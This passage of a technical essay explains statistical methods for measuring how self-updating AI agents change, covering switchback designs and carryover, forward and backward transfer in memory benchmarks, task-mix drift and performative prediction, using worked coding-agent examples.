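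The design fails if the carryover lasts longer than m. Suppose the agent solves 60% of tasks with the skill and 52% without it, but the tests it has repaired keep its success rate at 60% for a while after the evaluator hides the skill. The table shows the average estimate from a long experiment that uses 20-task blocks and drops the first five tasks of each block.

| How long the full benefit lasts after the skill is hidden | Estimated effect (true effect: 8 points) |
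|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 8.0 |
| 10 tasks | 6.7 |
| 20 tasks | 4.0 |
| 40 tasks | 2.0 |
| Permanently | 0 |

If a skill's effect persists permanently after the skill is removed, an AB/BA crossover trial would estimate only half of that effect. A long switchback experiment would miss nearly all of it, because almost every block without the skill comes after at least one block with it.

### How long a block should be

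Shorter blocks give more coin tosses, which make the two conditions comparable, but they also waste more outcomes. The table applies Hu's formula to 400 tasks with m = 5.

| Tasks per block | Coin tosses | Usable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 50% |
| 10 | 40 | 75% |
| 20 | 20 | 87.5% |
| 40 | 10 | 94% |

Iavor Bojinov, David Simchi-Levi and Jinglong Zhao worked out the best schedule for a known m under a "minimax" criterion. They chose the design with the smallest worst-case error, where a design's worst case is the pattern of outcomes, within fixed bounds, that makes its error largest. The resulting design uses a fair coin toss for each block of length m, with longer blocks at the start and end. For the coding agent, that means a toss about every five tasks.

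This determines how often to toss the coin once m is known, but not how to choose m, and a wrong m causes a larger error when blocks are short. If the benefit lasts for 10 tasks after the evaluator hides the skill, an analysis with m = 5 gives an average estimate of 4 points for five-task blocks and 6.7 points for 20-task blocks.

Hu found that dropping fixed blocks reduces the worst-case mean squared error further, by at least 32% in long experiments compared with tossing a coin for each fixed block. After each switch, the evaluator draws a random time until the next one, with a low chance of switching during the first m periods and a much higher chance afterwards. Most runs then last a little longer than m periods and end unpredictably.

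### Testing the effect and the carryover limit

The 400 tasks in the example contain only 20 independent coin tosses, too few to rely on the usual large-sample formulas. Liu and Zhong's test avoids them by using the tosses themselves:

1. Before the experiment, choose m and group neighbouring blocks into sections longer than m tasks.
2. Afterwards, keep only the sections that had one condition throughout, and drop the first m tasks of each.
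3. Calculate the difference in average success between the sections with the skill and those without it.
4. Leave the outcomes as they are, toss a new coin for each remaining section, and recalculate the difference. Repeat this many times.
5. The p-value is roughly the share of these differences that are at least as large as the real one.

If the skill makes no difference, the labels "with" and "without" are arbitrary, and the real difference should look like the differences under other random assignments. The test leaves out sections with mixed conditions because the hypothesis concerns only an agent that always has the skill or never does, not one that gains and loses it. In Liu and Zhong's simulations, a conventional test that re-tossed every block could find effects too often when there was no total effect.

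The test needs at least five remaining sections to reach significance at the 5% level, because four sections allow only 16 sets of labels and the p-value can't fall below 1/16, or about 6%. With m = 5, each of the coding agent's 20 blocks can be its own section, and the test can use them all. With m = 30, a section needs two blocks and is kept only if their two tosses agree, which happens half the time. That leaves five of the 10 sections on average, with a 38% chance of fewer than five. In one of Liu and Zhong's designs, with 300,000 ride requests in 300 blocks, the assumed carryover of 5,000 requests required six blocks per section, so there was a 98% chance of keeping too few sections.

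Liu and Zhong also devised a test of the assumed limit m. It checks whether outcomes in every second section, again excluding the first m tasks, depend on the coin toss for the last block of the previous section. If they do, carryover lasts longer than m. The evaluator starts with a short limit and tries longer ones until the test no longer rejects the limit. The rejected values give a lower bound on how long carryover lasts, but a failure to reject doesn't show that the limit is long enough. In simulations, the test was better at detecting carryover that continued just beyond m than carryover that appeared only after a longer delay.

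This test would probably miss a permanent effect. Once the coding agent has had the skill in an early block, the software tests it repaired help in every later block, regardless of the most recent coin toss. The carryover test then has almost nothing to detect, and the main test finds little difference between the two conditions. An operator who relied on both tests could delete a skill that had raised every later score by 8 points.

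### When the agent has a hidden state

Carryover may also fade gradually, with no clear end. Zeng, Adjaho and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* with 111 units over 48 periods. Each unit had a hidden state that affected its outcomes. In each period, the state equaled a fraction ρ of its previous value, plus 1 if the unit had been treated in the period before, plus random noise.

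The design redraws the assignments before each period until the treated and untreated units have similar past outcomes. This made the estimates less variable, but the estimator assumed that carryover lasted only one period. It was unbiased when ρ was zero. As ρ rose, the bias grew until it made up most of the error, and the benefit of better-matched groups became harder to see.

A simplified version shows how quickly this happens. If outcomes are proportional to the state and the evaluator tosses a fair coin in every period, the estimate captures a fraction 1 − ρᵐ of the true effect.

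| Persistence ρ | Captured with m = 1 | Captured with m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | almost 100% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% |

An agent's memory may be near the bottom of this table. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) followed an agent through 15 changing tasks in ScienceWorld, a simulated science environment. One version built its memory from all the tasks so far, and another only from the current task. A language model judged which entries were garbage or too general. The cumulative memory almost immediately had more of these entries than the other, and it continued to have more through the remaining tasks.

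### What single-patient trials can teach

Doctors face a similar problem when they want to know which of two treatments works better for a particular patient. In an "N-of-1" trial, the patient switches between the treatments several times, usually in random order. Daza (2026) notes in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* that other fields call such trials switchback experiments.

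The order of the treatments matters even when neither has any effect. Suppose the coding agent's tasks get harder, so its success rates over four blocks are 60%, 58%, 56% and 54%. Let A be a block with a useless skill and B a block without it.

| Order | Average in A | Average in B | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AABB | 59% | 55% | +4 |
| ABAB | 58% | 56% | +2 |
| ABBA | 57% | 57% | 0 |

Konigorski, Ried-Larsen and Schmid (2026), in *Digital N-of-1 trials and their application in experimental physiology*, consider AABB less useful for this reason. ABBA cancels a steady trend, but four blocks can't protect against every irregular change. Longer trials allow more varied orders.

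Many N-of-1 trials use an analytic washout. Schmid and Yang (2022), in *Bayesian Models for N-of-1 Trials*, describe a trial that compared two diets in 54 children with inflammatory bowel disease. Each diet period was meant to last eight weeks, and the researchers left out the first weekly pain score from each. Schmid and Yang call assumptions about how long carryover lasts "untestable". Liu and Zhong's test can partly check them, since it can reject an assumed limit that is too short, but it needs many more switches than the three planned for each child.

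Carryover is hard to estimate from one patient because it can appear only after a switch, and most trials have few switches. Pooling patients provides more switches, but researchers then have to assume that carryover follows a similar pattern in everyone. An operator with several copies of an agent in different teams could pool the copies' results the same way.

Results from one unit can also depend heavily on the statistical model. Daza describes a trial in which two researchers tested on themselves whether a short night raised their blood glucose. Each of the eight periods had one night of short or normal sleep, followed by two nights of recovery. Only one researcher recorded enough data. The first analysis found a small increase (p = 0.023), but after the researchers adjusted the model, they no longer found evidence of one (p = 0.66).

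Daza points out that people can't easily unlearn a skill, so education researchers often make only one switch, from no teaching to teaching. With a single agent, this design is little better than a before-and-after comparison.

### Updates that nobody can undo

A company with many deployments of an agent can do better by randomizing across them. Suppose it runs the coding agent for 40 teams, each with its own workspace and memory. It can choose 20 teams at random, install the skill only for them, and compare the two groups. This comparison doesn't require the skill's effect to wear off, so a permanent effect causes no bias.

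However, differences between teams add noise. If they are as large as in the crossover example, the standard error is again 3.5 points. Subtracting each team's pre-rollout score reduces the standard error to about 2.2 points.

If the company wants every team to have the skill eventually, it can install the skill in stages, in random order. This staggered rollout resembles what Daza calls a multiple baseline design, in which participants start the treatment at different times. In the example below, tasks get harder every week, and the skill's effect fades from 8 points in its first week to 5 in its second and 2 in its third. Scores in bold were earned with the skill installed.

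| Ten teams each | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill from week 2 | 60% | **66%** | **61%** | **56%** |
| Skill from week 3 | 60% | 58% | **64%** | **59%** |
| Skill from week 4 | 60% | 58% | 56% | **62%** |
| Skill after week 4 | 60% | 58% | 56% | 54% |

In week 4, comparing each of the first three groups with the last one gives effects of 2, 5 and 8 points, so one week's data show how the skill's effect fades over time. The evaluator should compare only with teams that don't have the skill yet. Between weeks 3 and 4, the teams that had just received it gained 6 points, while those that had used it since week 2 lost 5. Subtracting one change from the other gives an effect of 11 points instead of 8, because the older group's benefit was fading. Once every team has the skill, the evaluator has no valid comparison group.

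If an update's effects wear off, a company with many deployments can switch the update on and off in each one. Missault and colleagues' design treats the same share of units in every period and each unit equally often. In simulations and on real e-commerce data, it gave more precise estimates than switching each unit independently.

### Deployments that share memory

All of these comparisons between deployments assume that an update to one doesn't affect the others. Agents that read from and write to a shared library of skills break this assumption. If one team's agent uses the testing skill and then saves a lesson about checking its work, agents in the control group may read it. If they get half of the benefit that way, an 8-point effect will look like 4 points.

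The usual remedy is to randomise by cluster, so that all deployments sharing a memory get the same condition. But if the 40 teams form eight such clusters, the trial has only eight independent units. If they all share one memory, there is only one unit, and the company has to return to a switchback design.

Links between deployments can also change during a trial. Jia, Frazier and colleagues (2025), in *Experimentation Under Non-stationary Interference*, study the same problem with drivers who move around a city. Their method forms new clusters at the start of each block of time. It counts an outcome only if the unit and all those linked to it have been under one condition for the current period and the r periods before it. For average outcomes between 0 and 1, the bias is at most:

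e^(−r/t)

where t measures how long a unit's state takes to forget its past. The limit is 37 percentage points when r equals t, 5 when r is three times t, and less than 1 when r is five times t.

Two of the method's assumptions fit self-updating agents poorly. It assumes that the links change independently of the treatment, but a new skill may lead an agent to share more notes. It also assumes that the influence of past states fades, and the formula gives no useful limit for a memory that never fades. An operator can avoid the interference by giving each deployment a separate memory during the trial, if the setup allows it, but the result then describes agents that don't learn from one another.

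## How do forward and backward transfer measure help across tasks?

An effect that outlasts its block biases a switchback experiment, but researchers in continual learning, the study of systems that learn one task after another, measure this effect deliberately and call it transfer. Forward transfer is the effect of earlier learning on tasks the system has not yet learned from. Backward transfer is the effect of later learning on earlier tasks, and researchers call it forgetting when it is strongly negative.

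### A table of scores

A "task" in this field usually means a whole family of similar problems. Suppose the coding agent works through three families in turn: failing tests, database changes and page layout. The evaluator sets aside some problems from each family as held-out probes, which are used only for measurement and which the agent may not learn from. The agent attempts all the probes before it starts and again after finishing each family.

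*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) arranges such scores in a table, where R(i, j) is the score on task j after the system has learned from task i. The coding agent's table might look like this, with scores in per cent.

| Tested | Failing tests | Database changes | Page layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 40 | 40 | 30 |
| After failing tests | 60 | 45 | 30 |
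| After database changes | 55 | 65 | 38 |
| After page layout | 50 | 66 | 58 |

Let T be the number of tasks and b(i) the score on task i before any learning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define three measures:

- Average accuracy is the mean of the last row, R(T, i).
- Backward transfer is the mean of R(T, i) − R(i, i) over every task except the last.
- Forward transfer is the mean of R(i−1, i) − b(i) over every task except the first.

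For the coding agent, they come to:

Average accuracy: (50 + 66 + 58)/3 = 58

Backward transfer: [(50 − 60) + (66 − 65)]/2 = −4.5

Forward transfer: [(45 − 40) + (38 − 30)]/2 = +6.5

The agent improved at database changes and page layout before it had worked on either, but it later lost half its gains on failing tests.

Neither transfer measure includes what the agent gains from a family while working on it, which here is 20 points each time (40 to 60, 45 to 65 and 38 to 58). Over all three families, the average score rose by 21.3 points, from 36.7 to 58. That is 20 points from direct learning, plus 4.3 from forward transfer, minus 3 from forgetting. (The transfer terms are smaller than before because they are now averages over three families instead of two.)

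With 50 probes per family, the table's 12 scores require 600 attempts. The evaluator also has to restore the agent's saved state after every probe, or the agent may learn from the test.

Neural networks forget because training on new data overwrites the numbers that encode older knowledge. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained an ordinary network to recognise rotated digits across 20 tasks. Its backward transfer was −8 points after one pass through each task's data, and −40 after five passes. A self-updating agent keeps the same language model, so it forgets in other ways. It can delete a useful lesson, bury it under newer ones or retrieve the wrong one.

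### Which score to subtract

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato took b(i) from a network with random weights, which can only guess. A coding agent that guessed would solve almost nothing. If b(i) were therefore set to zero, the forward transfer of the agent being tested would be 41.5 points, nearly all of it ability that the language model already had. The right baseline is the agent before any updates, with the same model and its original harness. *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) makes a similar choice for models that keep training, subtracting the model's score before it trained on the task.

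*Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past* (2020) instead takes the score after learning from a task and subtracts the score of an independent model that learned only that task. The method it proposes scored 6.1 points higher than the independent models on a series of image-recognition tasks.

The two versions measure different things and can give opposite results. Suppose a new copy of the coding agent worked only on database changes and reached 68%. The original agent started that family with a 5-point advantage from its earlier work but finished at 65%, 3 points below the copy. Its earlier notes gave it a head start but may have hindered it later. The head start matters more to an operator whose agent will handle only a few database tasks.

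### When the memory is outside the model

*Is One Score Enough?* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adapts these measures to language models that keep a written memory. In its framework, SeqMem-Eval, each task is a single question or problem. Let A(i, s) be 1 if the model solves task i using the memory it had when it reached task s, and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Online accuracy | Average of A(i, i), the result when each task first arrives |
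| Held-out accuracy | Share of a separate set of tasks solved with the final memory |
| Backward transfer after t updates | Average of A(i, i + t) − A(i, i) |
| Forgetting after t updates | Average of the best result from A(i, i) to A(i, i + t), minus A(i, i + t) |

Dong and colleagues' backward transfer starts from an earlier point than Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's. It compares a later attempt with the first one, which the model made before its memory contained anything about that task. A positive value may therefore mean only that the model has seen the task and the feedback on it, and after one update that is all it can mean. Even then, Dong and colleagues found that the gain was often below 5 points and sometimes negative, and that it didn't grow reliably over longer horizons.

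Researchers tested eight memory methods on six benchmarks. Adding memory to Qwen3-8B raised its online accuracy in 39 of 44 comparisons with the model alone. On held-out tasks, the final memory raised accuracy in only 18 of the 44 and lowered it in 20.

One of the methods, ExpeL, stores successful attempts along with up to 20 general rules drawn from experience. Dong and colleagues ran one version with a single try at each task and another with up to three tries and a written reflection after each failure. The table gives the change in points relative to the model without memory.

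| Benchmark | Online, one try | Online, up to three tries | Held-out, one-try version | Held-out, three-try version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | +4.6 | +9.1 | +3.1 | 0.0 |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | +4.8 | +11.6 | +2.5 | 0.0 |
| APIBench (calling software tools) | +6.1 | +17.5 | −1.1 | +5.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (engineering) | +3.3 | +16.9 | +8.3 | +4.2 |
| MMLU-Pro (physics) | +2.2 | +14.1 | −3.1 | +3.1 |
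| ALFWorld (household tasks) | +6.4 | +26.4 | −16.7 | −12.5 |

The three-try version gained an average of 15.9 points online but almost nothing on held-out tasks, where it had only one try. The model without memory also had one try, so the extra attempts probably explain most of the online gain.

The one-try version gained 4.6 points online, which retries can't explain. Each online task is new to the memory when it arrives, so this gain is a form of forward transfer. It may not have carried over to the held-out tasks because neighbouring tasks in a stream often cover the same subject. A lesson from the last question is then more useful for the next one than for a sample from the whole benchmark. Some of the difference could also be chance. ALFWorld had only 24 held-out tasks, so a 12.5-point change there amounts to three tasks.

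Dong and colleagues traced one held-out engineering question, about how much steam condenses in a bare pipe, to see how a memory can lose something useful. At the first five checkpoints, ExpeL's list of 20 rules included between one and six about heat, and the model answered correctly at four of them. The stream then moved on to electrical engineering, and rules about that subject filled the list. At the last four checkpoints, no rules about heat remained, and the model got the question wrong every time. The model was still retrieving relevant past attempts, so Dong and colleagues attribute the wrong answers to the missing rules.

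That is plausible, but they picked this question because the model first got it right and later failed. The model also chooses its words partly at random. Its only early mistake came when the list had the most rules about heat. Putting the deleted rules back and asking the question several more times would have tested the explanation directly.

### How a maximum creates forgetting out of noise

Dong and colleagues' forgetting measure compares the final result with the best earlier one, an idea that Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. In their example, a network's accuracy on its first task is 70%, then 80%, 60% and 50% as it learns three more tasks. Backward transfer compares the last score with the first and shows a loss of 20 points. Chaudhry and colleagues prefer to compare the last score with the peak, which gives a loss of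 30 points, because the network improved before it got worse.

With noisy scores, however, the peak is partly luck. Suppose an agent always has a 50% chance of solving a certain task, and an evaluator tests it twice. The chance of at least one success is 75%, so the best result averages 0.75, while the second result averages 0.5. Measured forgetting therefore averages 0.25, although the agent has lost nothing.

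If an agent has a constant chance p of solving a task and the evaluator tests it k times, the apparent forgetting averages 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ − p.

| Chance of solving the task | 2 tests | 3 tests | 5 tests | 10 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.55 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The error grows with the number of tests. In SeqMem-Eval, a longer horizon includes more checkpoints, so apparent forgetting would rise with the horizon even if the memory never changed. Dong and colleagues found that forgetting generally rose with the horizon, and they interpret this as later updates interfering with earlier knowledge. Interference may well explain some of the rise, but their curves can't show how much. Chaudhry and colleagues' measure is less affected because each score is an average over a whole test set, which is much less noisy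 than one attempt at one task.

Backward transfer avoids this problem because it subtracts one result from another without first picking the best. Its average is therefore zero when there is no real change.

*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) also uses the best past score, in this case to study models that keep training. It splits the net change in a model's score into "attained gain", the rise from the starting score to the best so far, and "unrecovered loss", the drop from that best to the current score. In one coding experiment, the gain was 41.8 points and the loss was 12.4, so reporting only the net improvement of 29.4 would have hidden the loss. To deal with the bias, Shen and colleagues suggest cross-fitting, which uses one set of attempts to pick the best checkpoint and a separate set to score it. If nothing has changed, the apparent loss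 then averages zero. The method can instead understate the loss, because the checkpoint it picks may not be the true best.

Others estimate how much change to expect from chance and subtract it. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) counts the questions that a model answered correctly before further training and incorrectly afterwards, then subtracts the number expected from lucky guesses. On questions with four options, a model that scores 70% both times would lose about 3% of the questions this way by chance. This correction covers guesses between listed options, which coding tasks don't have. For an agent, the evaluator can test one unchanged version repeatedly, because any "forgetting" it shows must be noise. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) does this by replaying every saved checkpoint three times with new random seeds.

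### Percentages of small scores

In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured transfer across very different environments, including household chores, online shopping and databases. Their system, LifeMem, groups recorded attempts that follow a similar workflow and writes a set of skills for each group. For backward transfer, they divided the change in each score by the earlier score. The table shows the average percentage change for LifeMem and three other memory methods.

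| Method | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeMem | +5.66% | +3.11% | +6.68% |
| ExpeL | +3.10% | −0.28% | −1.17% |
| Synapse | −7.04% | −0.60% | −2.24% |
| AutoSkill | −8.54% | −9.09% | −6.17% |

LifeMem was the only method with a positive average on all three models. These averages are percentages of the earlier scores, so LifeMem's 5.66% amounts to about 2.3 percentage points. Dividing by the earlier score also gives a lot of weight to benchmarks where the agent's earlier score was low. With GPT-4o-mini, AutoSkill fell from 27 to 9 solved tasks out of 134 on ALFWorld, a drop of 13 percentage points that counts as −67%. Its average over the other seven benchmarks was only −0.2%.

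The test sets were small enough that one task could noticeably change the score. Qiu and colleagues illustrate their formula with Synapse on a set of 48 web-browsing tasks, where the score fell from 77.08% to 75.00%. They describe this relative change of −2.70% as a negative effect of later learning, but the drop amounts to a single task.

They also tested LifeMem on two kinds of task that it had not learned from, comparing it with an agent without memory. On 100 fact-checking tasks, LifeMem raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 40% to 49% and DeepSeek's from 39% to 46%. On 50 airline customer-service tasks, each model solved three more with LifeMem. All four scores were higher with LifeMem, but none of the gains is clearly too large to be due to chance.

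### Two rounds of updates on Terminal-Bench

An operator who improves an agent repeatedly needs to know whether the second round of changes builds on the first or undoes it. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested this with three optimisers, programs that rewrite an agent's harness:

- GEPA rewrites the prompt.
- Meta-Harness, from Lee and colleagues, edits the harness code.
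- RELAI-VCL may edit any part of the harness but rejects edits that break tasks the agent could already solve.

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi work for RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

All three optimisers started from the same agent, running GPT-5.5. In the first phase, each had 200 attempts to improve the agent on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2. The researchers then tested the resulting agents on those 12 tasks plus 10 new ones. In the second phase, each optimiser had another 200 attempts on all 22 tasks.

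RELAI-VCL had the highest "transfer" score after the first phase, at 72.7%, compared with 68.2% for Meta-Harness, 56.8% for the original agent and 54.5% for GEPA. But this score covers all 22 tasks, including the 12 the optimisers had already worked on. The agent attempted each task twice, so each percentage can be converted into a number of successes out of 44. Subtracting the successes on the 12 earlier tasks gives the result on the 10 new ones.

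| Harness after phase 1 | Old tasks, successes in 24 | All tasks, successes in 44 | New tasks, successes in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 15 | 25 | 10 |
| GEPA | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Meta-Harness | 16 | 30 | 14 |
| RELAI-VCL | 19 | 32 | 13 |

(The subtraction assumes that both published scores use the same attempts at the old tasks. For RELAI-VCL it gives 65%, the figure that Wang and colleagues report for the new tasks.)

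Meta-Harness did slightly better than RELAI-VCL on the new tasks, but RELAI-VCL had the highest combined score because of its results on the old ones. With 20 attempts, chance alone would typically shift the difference between two harnesses by about three successes. The study therefore can't establish which of the two transferred better, or even that either beat the original agent.

GEPA's poor result is easier to believe because its prompt was tailored to the old tasks. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and included lessons named after three of those tasks, with exact file paths and error messages.

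After the second phase, RELAI-VCL had 34 successes in 44 attempts, GEPA had 32 and Meta-Harness had 26. Wang and colleagues conclude that gains built up only when the optimiser guarded against breaking old tasks as it searched. But RELAI-VCL gained only two more successes, and the optimisers differ in several other ways. Meta-Harness got worse because it replaced its harness even though every new candidate had scored lower. Keeping the old harness would have left it at 30 successes.

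The published scores also can't show whether the second phase caused any forgetting, because the final score again combines all 22 tasks instead of reporting the 12 old ones separately.

### What a transfer score needs before it can show a cause

Backward transfer compares two scores on the same probes, so harder tasks can't distort it as they did the before-and-after comparison of the testing skill. But other things can still change between the two tests.

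In the coding agent's table, the score on failing tests fell from 60% to 50%. Suppose the evaluator had saved a frozen copy of the agent after that first family and retested it at the end, alongside the updated agent. If the frozen copy scored 52%, perhaps because the provider had changed the underlying model, then later learning caused only 2 of the 10 lost points. Forward transfer needs the same check. If the un-updated agent would score 43% on database changes when the agent that learned from earlier tasks scores 45%, the benefit of earlier learning is 2 points instead of 5.

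*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends a matched comparison of this kind, between an agent with its accumulated memory and a reset copy. It also separates four ways a lesson can fail: the agent may no longer have it, may not retrieve it, may retrieve it but not use it, or may use it without benefit. A transfer score can't show which of these happened, although each needs a different fix. In the steam-pipe example, better retrieval would not have brought back rules already deleted from memory.

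A control doesn't make the effect of earlier work fade, and it doesn't need to, because that effect is what transfer measures. The 5 points that the coding agent gained on database changes because of its earlier work are carryover, which crossover trials try to remove. A washout would erase this gain, and a switchback analysis that dropped the first few tasks after each switch would discard some of the evidence for it.

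A transfer table usually describes a single order of tasks, so it is still worth varying the order, as crossover trials do. With GPT-4o-mini, LifeMem's average final score was 44.1% when Qiu and colleagues grouped similar tasks and 39.6% when they shuffled them. An evaluator could start several copies of the original agent on different orders and compare their tables. Dong and colleagues used only one order per benchmark because each new order means rerunning every memory update and every test.

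## What if the tasks themselves change?

A transfer table keeps its test problems fixed, but a working agent has to handle whatever tasks it receives. Some changes in those tasks would happen even without the self-update, and researchers call this drift. For example, the coding agent's team may start on a new product, or its customers may report different bugs.

The update can also change which tasks the agent gets. For example, a team that sees the agent testing its work may give it harder bugs. An agent that picks its own jobs from a backlog may pick different ones after an update. The agent's earlier work also affects its later tasks, since it may have to repair code next month that it wrote this month.

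### A score that falls while the agent improves

Suppose 80% of the coding agent's tasks are easy and 20% are hard. Before the update, it solves 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones, or 78% overall. After the update, it solves 92% and 40%, but only 40% of its tasks are now easy, so its overall rate is 60.8%. The table also includes the two scores that don't appear in any log.

| | Old mix (80% easy) | New mix (40% easy) |
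|---|---|---|
| Old version | 78.0% | 54.0% |
| Updated version | 81.6% | 60.8% |

The update adds 3.6 points on the old task mix. It adds 6.8 points on the new mix, because it helps most with hard tasks and the new mix has more of them. The raw score still falls by 17.2 points.

The update's effect on the success rate depends on which tasks the team would have sent without it.

| Share of easy tasks without the update | Old version's score | Effect of the update |
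|---|---|---|
| 40% (all of the change is drift) | 54.0% | +6.8 |
| 60% (half of it is drift) | 66.0% | −5.2 |
| 80% (the update caused all of it) | 78.0% | −17.2 |

In the middle row, drift lowers the score by 12 points and the harder work that the update attracts lowers it by another 12. The agent's better performance raises it by 6.8.

A fork can't distinguish these cases because both copies get the same tasks, but a company can distinguish them by installing the skill for a random half of its teams. The teams without the skill show how the task mix would have drifted anyway, and the difference in mix between the two groups estimates the skill's effect. With only one agent, the evaluator has to find some other way to learn why the tasks changed, such as asking the team.

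Even a real drop of 17.2 points might not be bad for the team. Out of 100 tasks, the old version solved 72 easy ones and 6 hard ones, while the updated version solved about 37 and 24. If a hard task is worth more than about twice as much as an easy one, the team gets more value than before.

### Adjusting for difficulty

An evaluator who notices that the tasks got harder may compare easy tasks with easy tasks and hard tasks with hard tasks. This gives a gain of 2 points on easy tasks and 10 points on hard ones. If drift made the tasks harder, this adjustment is correct, because the update did not cause the added difficulty.

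If the update made the tasks harder, adjusting for difficulty removes part of the update's effect, because some of that effect comes through difficulty. The adjusted figure measures only the update's other effects on the score. A developer who wants to ship the skill to teams with a fixed workload needs that figure, while an operator who wants to predict this team's success rate needs the unadjusted one.

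The label "hard" can also come to cover different tasks. Before the update, the team may have sent the agent only the mildest of its hard bugs and fixed the worst ones itself. If the team now sends the worst ones too, the agent's success rate on hard tasks could fall even though it has improved on every one of them. Labels based on the agent's own behaviour, such as how long it took over a task, are even riskier, because the update can change a task's label even when the task is the same.

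### Fixed probes and reweighting

Giving both versions the same held-out probes avoids the problem of changing labels. With enough probes of each type, the evaluator can also work out the effect for any mix:

Effect = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + …

Here q is each task type's share of the mix, and d is the update's effect on that type. If the effects are 2 and 10 points, an even mix of easy and hard tasks gives an average effect of 6 points.

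Without probes, the evaluator can reweight the log. Each old task is weighted by its type's share of the new mix divided by that type's share of the old one, which gives 0.5 for easy tasks and 3 for hard ones. The old version's reweighted score is 54%, the figure missing from the log. But this estimate depends heavily on a few hard tasks. If the old log has 60 tasks, 12 of them hard, the reweighted log carries about as much information as 30 equally weighted tasks.

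Reweighting can't account for a type of task that the old version never met, because there are no old results to reweight. Suppose 10% of the new tasks involve a mobile app, 40% are easy and 50% are hard. The updated agent solves 20% of the app tasks and 58.8% of all tasks. The old version would have scored 51 percentage points from the easy and hard tasks, plus between 0 and 10 from the app tasks, so the update's effect could be anywhere from −2.2 to +7.8 points. Probes written before the app existed won't help either. The evaluator has to run a saved copy of the old version on some of the new tasks.

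Results on familiar tasks can be misleading about whether an update will help or hurt on new ones. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, tasks from four "worlds": issues in one code repository, file-handling tasks in the simulated apps of AppWorld, measurements in ScienceWorld's laboratory, and faulty queries to a financial database. The agent kept records of its earlier attempts in its input. Within a world, the best way of choosing those records raised the average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%, with each task scored before the agent could learn from it.

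The researchers then moved the memories between worlds. These memories came from agents whose models had also received further training, but one of the tests paired them with the original model, which had not. Under both memory policies they tried, memory from each of the other three worlds raised success on the repository issues and lowered it on the AppWorld tasks. If an operator moved an agent from code to apps, a memory that had helped could therefore start to hurt its performance.

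The gain on repository issues is odd, since records of laboratory measurements contain nothing about that code. Similarly, Sonnet gained as much from insight cards on unrelated subjects as from relevant ones. Examples of completed attempts may simply encourage the agent to finish, and Mirtaheri and colleagues did find that memory from the same world reduced unfinished attempts in all four worlds. But they don't identify what caused the transfer, and they tested only one adapted agent for each policy and source world.

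An evaluator who can't sort tasks into types can still put an upper bound on the effect of drift. The total variation distance between two mixes is half the sum of the absolute differences in their shares, or 0.4 in the easy-and-hard example. A fixed agent's average score can't change by more than that, which here is 40 points. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guaranteed minimum gain for a series of accepted updates, and subtracts the accumulated distance when the tasks drift. The subtraction is safe but very cautious. In the example, the old version lost 24 points from the change in mix, and deducting 40 would leave almost no update with a guaranteed gain.

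### When the tasks respond to the agent

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) developed a theory of predictions that influence what they predict. For example, a forecast of an epidemic may lead a government to prevent it. The theory also suits an agent whose users respond to its abilities.

Let θ be the version in use and D(θ) the tasks that arrive once people have responded to it. The performative risk of θ is its average loss on tasks from D(θ). Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, also define a decoupled risk, which is the average loss of one version on the tasks that another version attracts. If the update caused the whole change in mix, the 78.0% and 60.8% in the first table correspond to performative risks, and the 81.6% and 54.0% to decoupled ones. (The table shows success rates, so higher is better.)

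A version is performatively stable if it does at least as well as any other version on the tasks it attracts. It is performatively optimal if it does best when each version is judged on the tasks that version attracts. These can be different versions. An operator who always compares the two versions on the tasks now arriving will adopt the update, which succeeds on 81.6% of them against 78.0% for the old version. The operator will never go back, because the update also does better on the tasks that arrive after it is adopted, by 60.8% to 54.0%. The updated version is therefore stable, but the old one is optimal by success rate, with 78.0% on the tasks it attracts against the update's 60.8%. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021), a study of how to minimise performative risk directly, describes a more extreme case, in which methods that search for a stable model settle on the one with the highest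 performative risk.

Lee and Zrnic add drift to the theory. In their model, the tasks at time t come from a mixture:

Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ)D(θ) + αₜPₜ

Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is its share. Suppose half of the coding agent's tasks are automatic alerts, and the share of easy alerts falls from 80% to 40% whatever the agent does. People choose the other half, sending the old version 80% easy tasks and the updated version 40%. After the drop in easy alerts, the old version would face 60% easy tasks overall and the updated one 40%, as in the middle row of the earlier table.

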